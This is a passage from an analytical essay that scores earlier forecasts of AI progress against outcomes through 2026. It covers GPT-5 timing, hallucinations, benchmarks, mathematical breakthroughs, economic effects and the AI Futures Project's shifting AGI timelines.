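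One commenter made a more careful sceptical prediction, with 80% confidence, that AI would not invent new things in science and technology "roughly the way humans do it" until someone made a breakthrough bigger than the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. AI's mathematical results in 2026 count against this. But the prediction is hard to refute, because the commenter could still reply that AI does not invent things as people do, or that a laboratory made the breakthrough without announcing it.

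Taylor underestimated how quickly language models would improve. She had expected them to keep failing at some word and grid puzzles that people find easy, such as filling a square with coloured stones so that exactly one row and one column have a single colour. Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments and gave a 70% chance that an AI agent would solve a harder grid puzzle by the end of 2024. Taylor thought the best model would probably solve fewer than four of eight such problems. OpenAI's o1 solved seven, and she told her readers to credit the forecasters accordingly.

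She had said beforehand that such a result would suggest language models were improving about 1.6 times as fast in the short term as she had thought. She said it would not change her AGI timeline much, because she expected AGI to need many techniques besides language models.

### GPT-5 and hallucinations

LessWrong's census of December 2023 provides a fairer test than a list of striking quotations, because it counts every answer equally. It asked respondents for the probability that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024. The median of the 471 answers was 60%, with quartiles of 40% and 75%. According to *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023), the post that invited people to take part, the census stayed open until at least 1 January 2024, so the forecasts covered about a year.

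Forecasts of when OpenAI would announce GPT-5 were seven months too early. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) gives the announcement date as 7 August 2025. The median forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

The average respondent did slightly worse than that. When an event does not happen, the average Brier score depends on both the mean answer *m* and the standard deviation *s* of the answers:

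average score = *m*² + *s*² = 0.56² + 0.248² = 0.375

The mean forecast of 56% would have scored only 0.314. The difference, *s*², is the benefit of pooling the answers.

Forecasters on Metaculus were a little less hopeful. A second version of the question, from Metaculus (2023), closed on 1 January 2024 with a median of 22 January 2025 and an interquartile range from 15 June 2024 to 30 August 2025. A straight line between the lower quartile and the median gives about a 48% chance of an announcement by the end of 2024. The true date was late in the interquartile range. One question is not enough to show that Metaculus users forecast better than LessWrong users.

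Census respondents also estimated the chance that hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence, would be solved. The median of 420 answers was 20%. The organiser had picked questions that he expected to settle by the end of 2024, and compared this one with a prediction market. *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, a Manifold market on the same subject, allowed another year, and late in 2025 its traders put the chance at 8%. Models still hallucinated at the end of that year, so the answer is no under either deadline. The median scores 0.04 and the average respondent scores 0.126.

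This is a good result, but "solved" is a demanding standard and a sceptical answer was the easy one. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) set a lower bar, a model that hallucinated a fifth as often as GPT-4 had at its release, by 30 June 2025. That did not happen either. The 65 forecasters had come down to 10% by the end, but their score over the life of the question was −85.7. On this scale a constant probability *p* for the correct answer earns

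100 × (1 + log₂ *p*)

so a constant 50% earns 0, and −85.7 corresponds to a *p* of 28%. Over the two years, then, the crowd did as badly as someone who always gave a 72% chance that hallucinations would fall fivefold in time.

| Forecast | Made | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressman: most parties see control of AI as largely solved within a year | October 2023 | 80% | No | 0.64 |
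| Census median: GPT-5 released before the end of 2024 | December 2023 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Metaculus: GPT-5 announced before the end of 2024 | 1 January 2024 | about 48% | No | 0.23 |
| Christiano: AI solves the grid puzzle by the end of 2024 | about January 2024 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Census median: hallucinations solved | December 2023 | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The census also asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans did at the time. Of the 425 people who answered, a quarter named 2026 or an earlier year, and some of them thought GPT-4 already qualified. The question did not specify whether AI had to do all of these tasks or only some, so most of this group could claim to have been right.

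### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before ChatGPT. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best scores on several benchmarks in June 2022. On MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, the best model at the time of the contest scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

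Participants in the XPT, the 2022 tournament, repeated this mistake. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked their short-term forecasts against the outcomes. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
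| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were more accurate on all four questions. That weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' long timelines over the experts' shorter ones, but four questions about tests, three of them about similar abilities, are a narrow basis for judging AGI forecasts.

AI researchers have a mixed record. Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with LessWrong users, graded their survey answers in *Asterisk* magazine in 2023. He found that the dates from the 2016 survey had held up well. But in the summer of 2022, researchers predicted that some tasks were still years away when AI could do them within months or arguably could already.

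Benjamin Todd's October 2026 comparison covers the most recent forecasts. In March 2025 he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and readers accused him of believing company hype. Eighteen months later he concluded that AI had progressed faster than he expected, and that superforecasters and the public had expected even slower progress than he had. His own numbers come partly from a forecasting panel that he joined in August 2025.

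| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by METR | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

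Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he set many forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also misread low scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%. On a steady trend, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both double the score. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards.

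Company leaders did best in Todd's comparison. They were mostly slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Taylor graded them more harshly. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and Taylor marked this false six months later. Both verdicts are reasonable, since Taylor asked whether it had happened by the deadline and Todd asked how far off the leaders were. But allowing up to three times as long makes a large difference to longer forecasts. On that basis, something predicted in late 2023 to happen within three years could take until 2032.

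Forecasts from the same period erred in both directions, though most of the large errors were underestimates of AI. Planned Obsolescence scored 11 predictions about 2025 that its author had registered in December 2024. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. Todd may turn out to have overestimated revenue, because he predicted $225 billion for the end of 2026.

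### Mathematics in autumn 2026

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. AI apparently solved such a problem 21 months later, and by October 2026 it had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

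A forecaster with a median of 2054 who assumed the same chance every year would have given this about a 4% chance of happening within 21 months. One surprise of this size does not discredit a group, but together with the errors on MATH and FrontierMath, it is good evidence that researchers and forecasters consistently underestimated how good AI would be at mathematics.

Todd did no better here. He had put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027 at 7%, which gives a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few people who expected this. He predicted in 2025 that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year, which Marcus called "pure fantasy".

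Changing the deadline can reverse a forecast's grade. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor marked the forecast wrong, with a Brier score of 0.36. A sceptic who gave the same event 2% scored almost perfectly. Yet AI apparently solved such a problem less than nine months after McLau's deadline and decades before the median date in the researchers' survey, so his view of mathematics was a better guide in 2024 than theirs.

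In an unusually specific 2023 forecast, Steinhardt described "GPT-2030", the language model he expected in 2030 if trends continued. He thought it would be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics. To make the mathematics prediction testable, he proposed giving five random theorem statements from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* to the model and to the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego. He put a 50% chance on the model solving a larger share than the median professor and being faster than the median on those it solved.

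A system that settles questions no mathematician could answer would very probably win that contest. The exact test is flawed because a model may have read the published proofs during training, but open problems avoid this flaw. Steinhardt's expectation therefore came true about four years early, although many people in 2023 would have considered it extravagant. This evidence doesn't show that he was overconfident or underconfident, because a 50% forecast receives the same penalty whether or not the event happens.

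A computer can check answers in mathematics, so a laboratory can train a model on enormous numbers of attempts without asking people to judge them. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence that AI can do work whose quality is hard to measure, such as managing a team. The prediction of AGI by 2026 remains wrong because it covered most kinds of intellectual work, though a forum member who made it could cite these theorems as proof of having understood the direction of AI better than the experts did.

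### Jobs and economic growth

Effects on the economy have been much slower to appear. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Like most forecasters, he expected no large change in employment or gross domestic product by late 2026, and none occurred.

People who predicted upheaval were wrong by a wide margin. In 2025 David Patterson said there was "zero chance" that AGI, which he defined as AI capable of doing all jobs, would not exist by the end of 2026. Emad Mostaque, the former head of the company behind Stable Diffusion, expected AI to be able to do any job on a screen better, faster and more cheaply than people within a year. A machine that could do this for every office job would give employers such a strong reason to use it that some effect on employment should be visible, even though these predictions are about ability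 and a company may keep its staff for some time after a machine could replace them.

AI's small share of work and output helps to explain the contrast. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters on Todd's panel had expected 4%. AI revenue of $100 billion a year was also more than they had expected, but it is still less than a tenth of a percent of world output. That revenue could double several times without much effect on the growth figures.

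In 2025 Matthew Barnett predicted that the *AI 2027* scenario would look roughly correct "based on vibes" until about 2029, while US growth stayed below 15% a year and the share of people in the labour force did not halve. His deadline is still three years away, but his description fits late 2026 well. This suggests that Metaculus users and forum members would have made fewer mistakes if they had given separate dates for AI's capabilities and their effects.

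### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has repeatedly updated its estimates and explained why. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated from the scenario's numerical predictions that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted speed. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. More data raised the main estimate to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. At the August rate, the 20 months from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to December 2026 brought roughly 14 to 18 months of its predicted progress. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

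The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2025, the group's rough median forecast for a similar milestone was 2028. The table shows how the two forecasters' medians changed after that.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
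| Spring 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the spring change mainly to METR's measurements of task length. New models had stayed on the fast trend of recent years, and METR had revised its test, which made the trend steeper. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for task lengths from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him, so he lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

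By August the group had added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue, and all three gave similar dates. The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still had wide ranges. Lifland's median was January 2030, but his 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2^0.8. By that estimate, events were five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expected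 a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Even his model, the most aggressive of the group's, had implied less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times by November. To reach even odds, someone who started at 4% would need METR's findings to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it was not. Close access to a laboratory might provide evidence that strong. The forecasters also had doubts about their model, so their true starting probability may have been higher.

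Outsiders can't check most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, still found the conclusion consistent with what the companies had been reporting, and noted that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

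Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but later changed his mind about their implications. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people were revising their views too quickly. Some of the acceleration probably came from more computing power for experiments. If AI accounted for only half of a twofold speed-up, its contribution would be a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

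His other objection is more important for AGI forecasts. METR measured the automation of AI research, which many people with long timelines already accept could happen soon. They doubt that an excellent automated AI researcher would quickly lead to a system that surpasses experts in every other field, because that may require data that a laboratory cannot collect by itself. METR's report contains no evidence on that step. A reader could therefore accept all of METR's estimates, expect automated AI research a year or more sooner, and barely change their AGI forecast.
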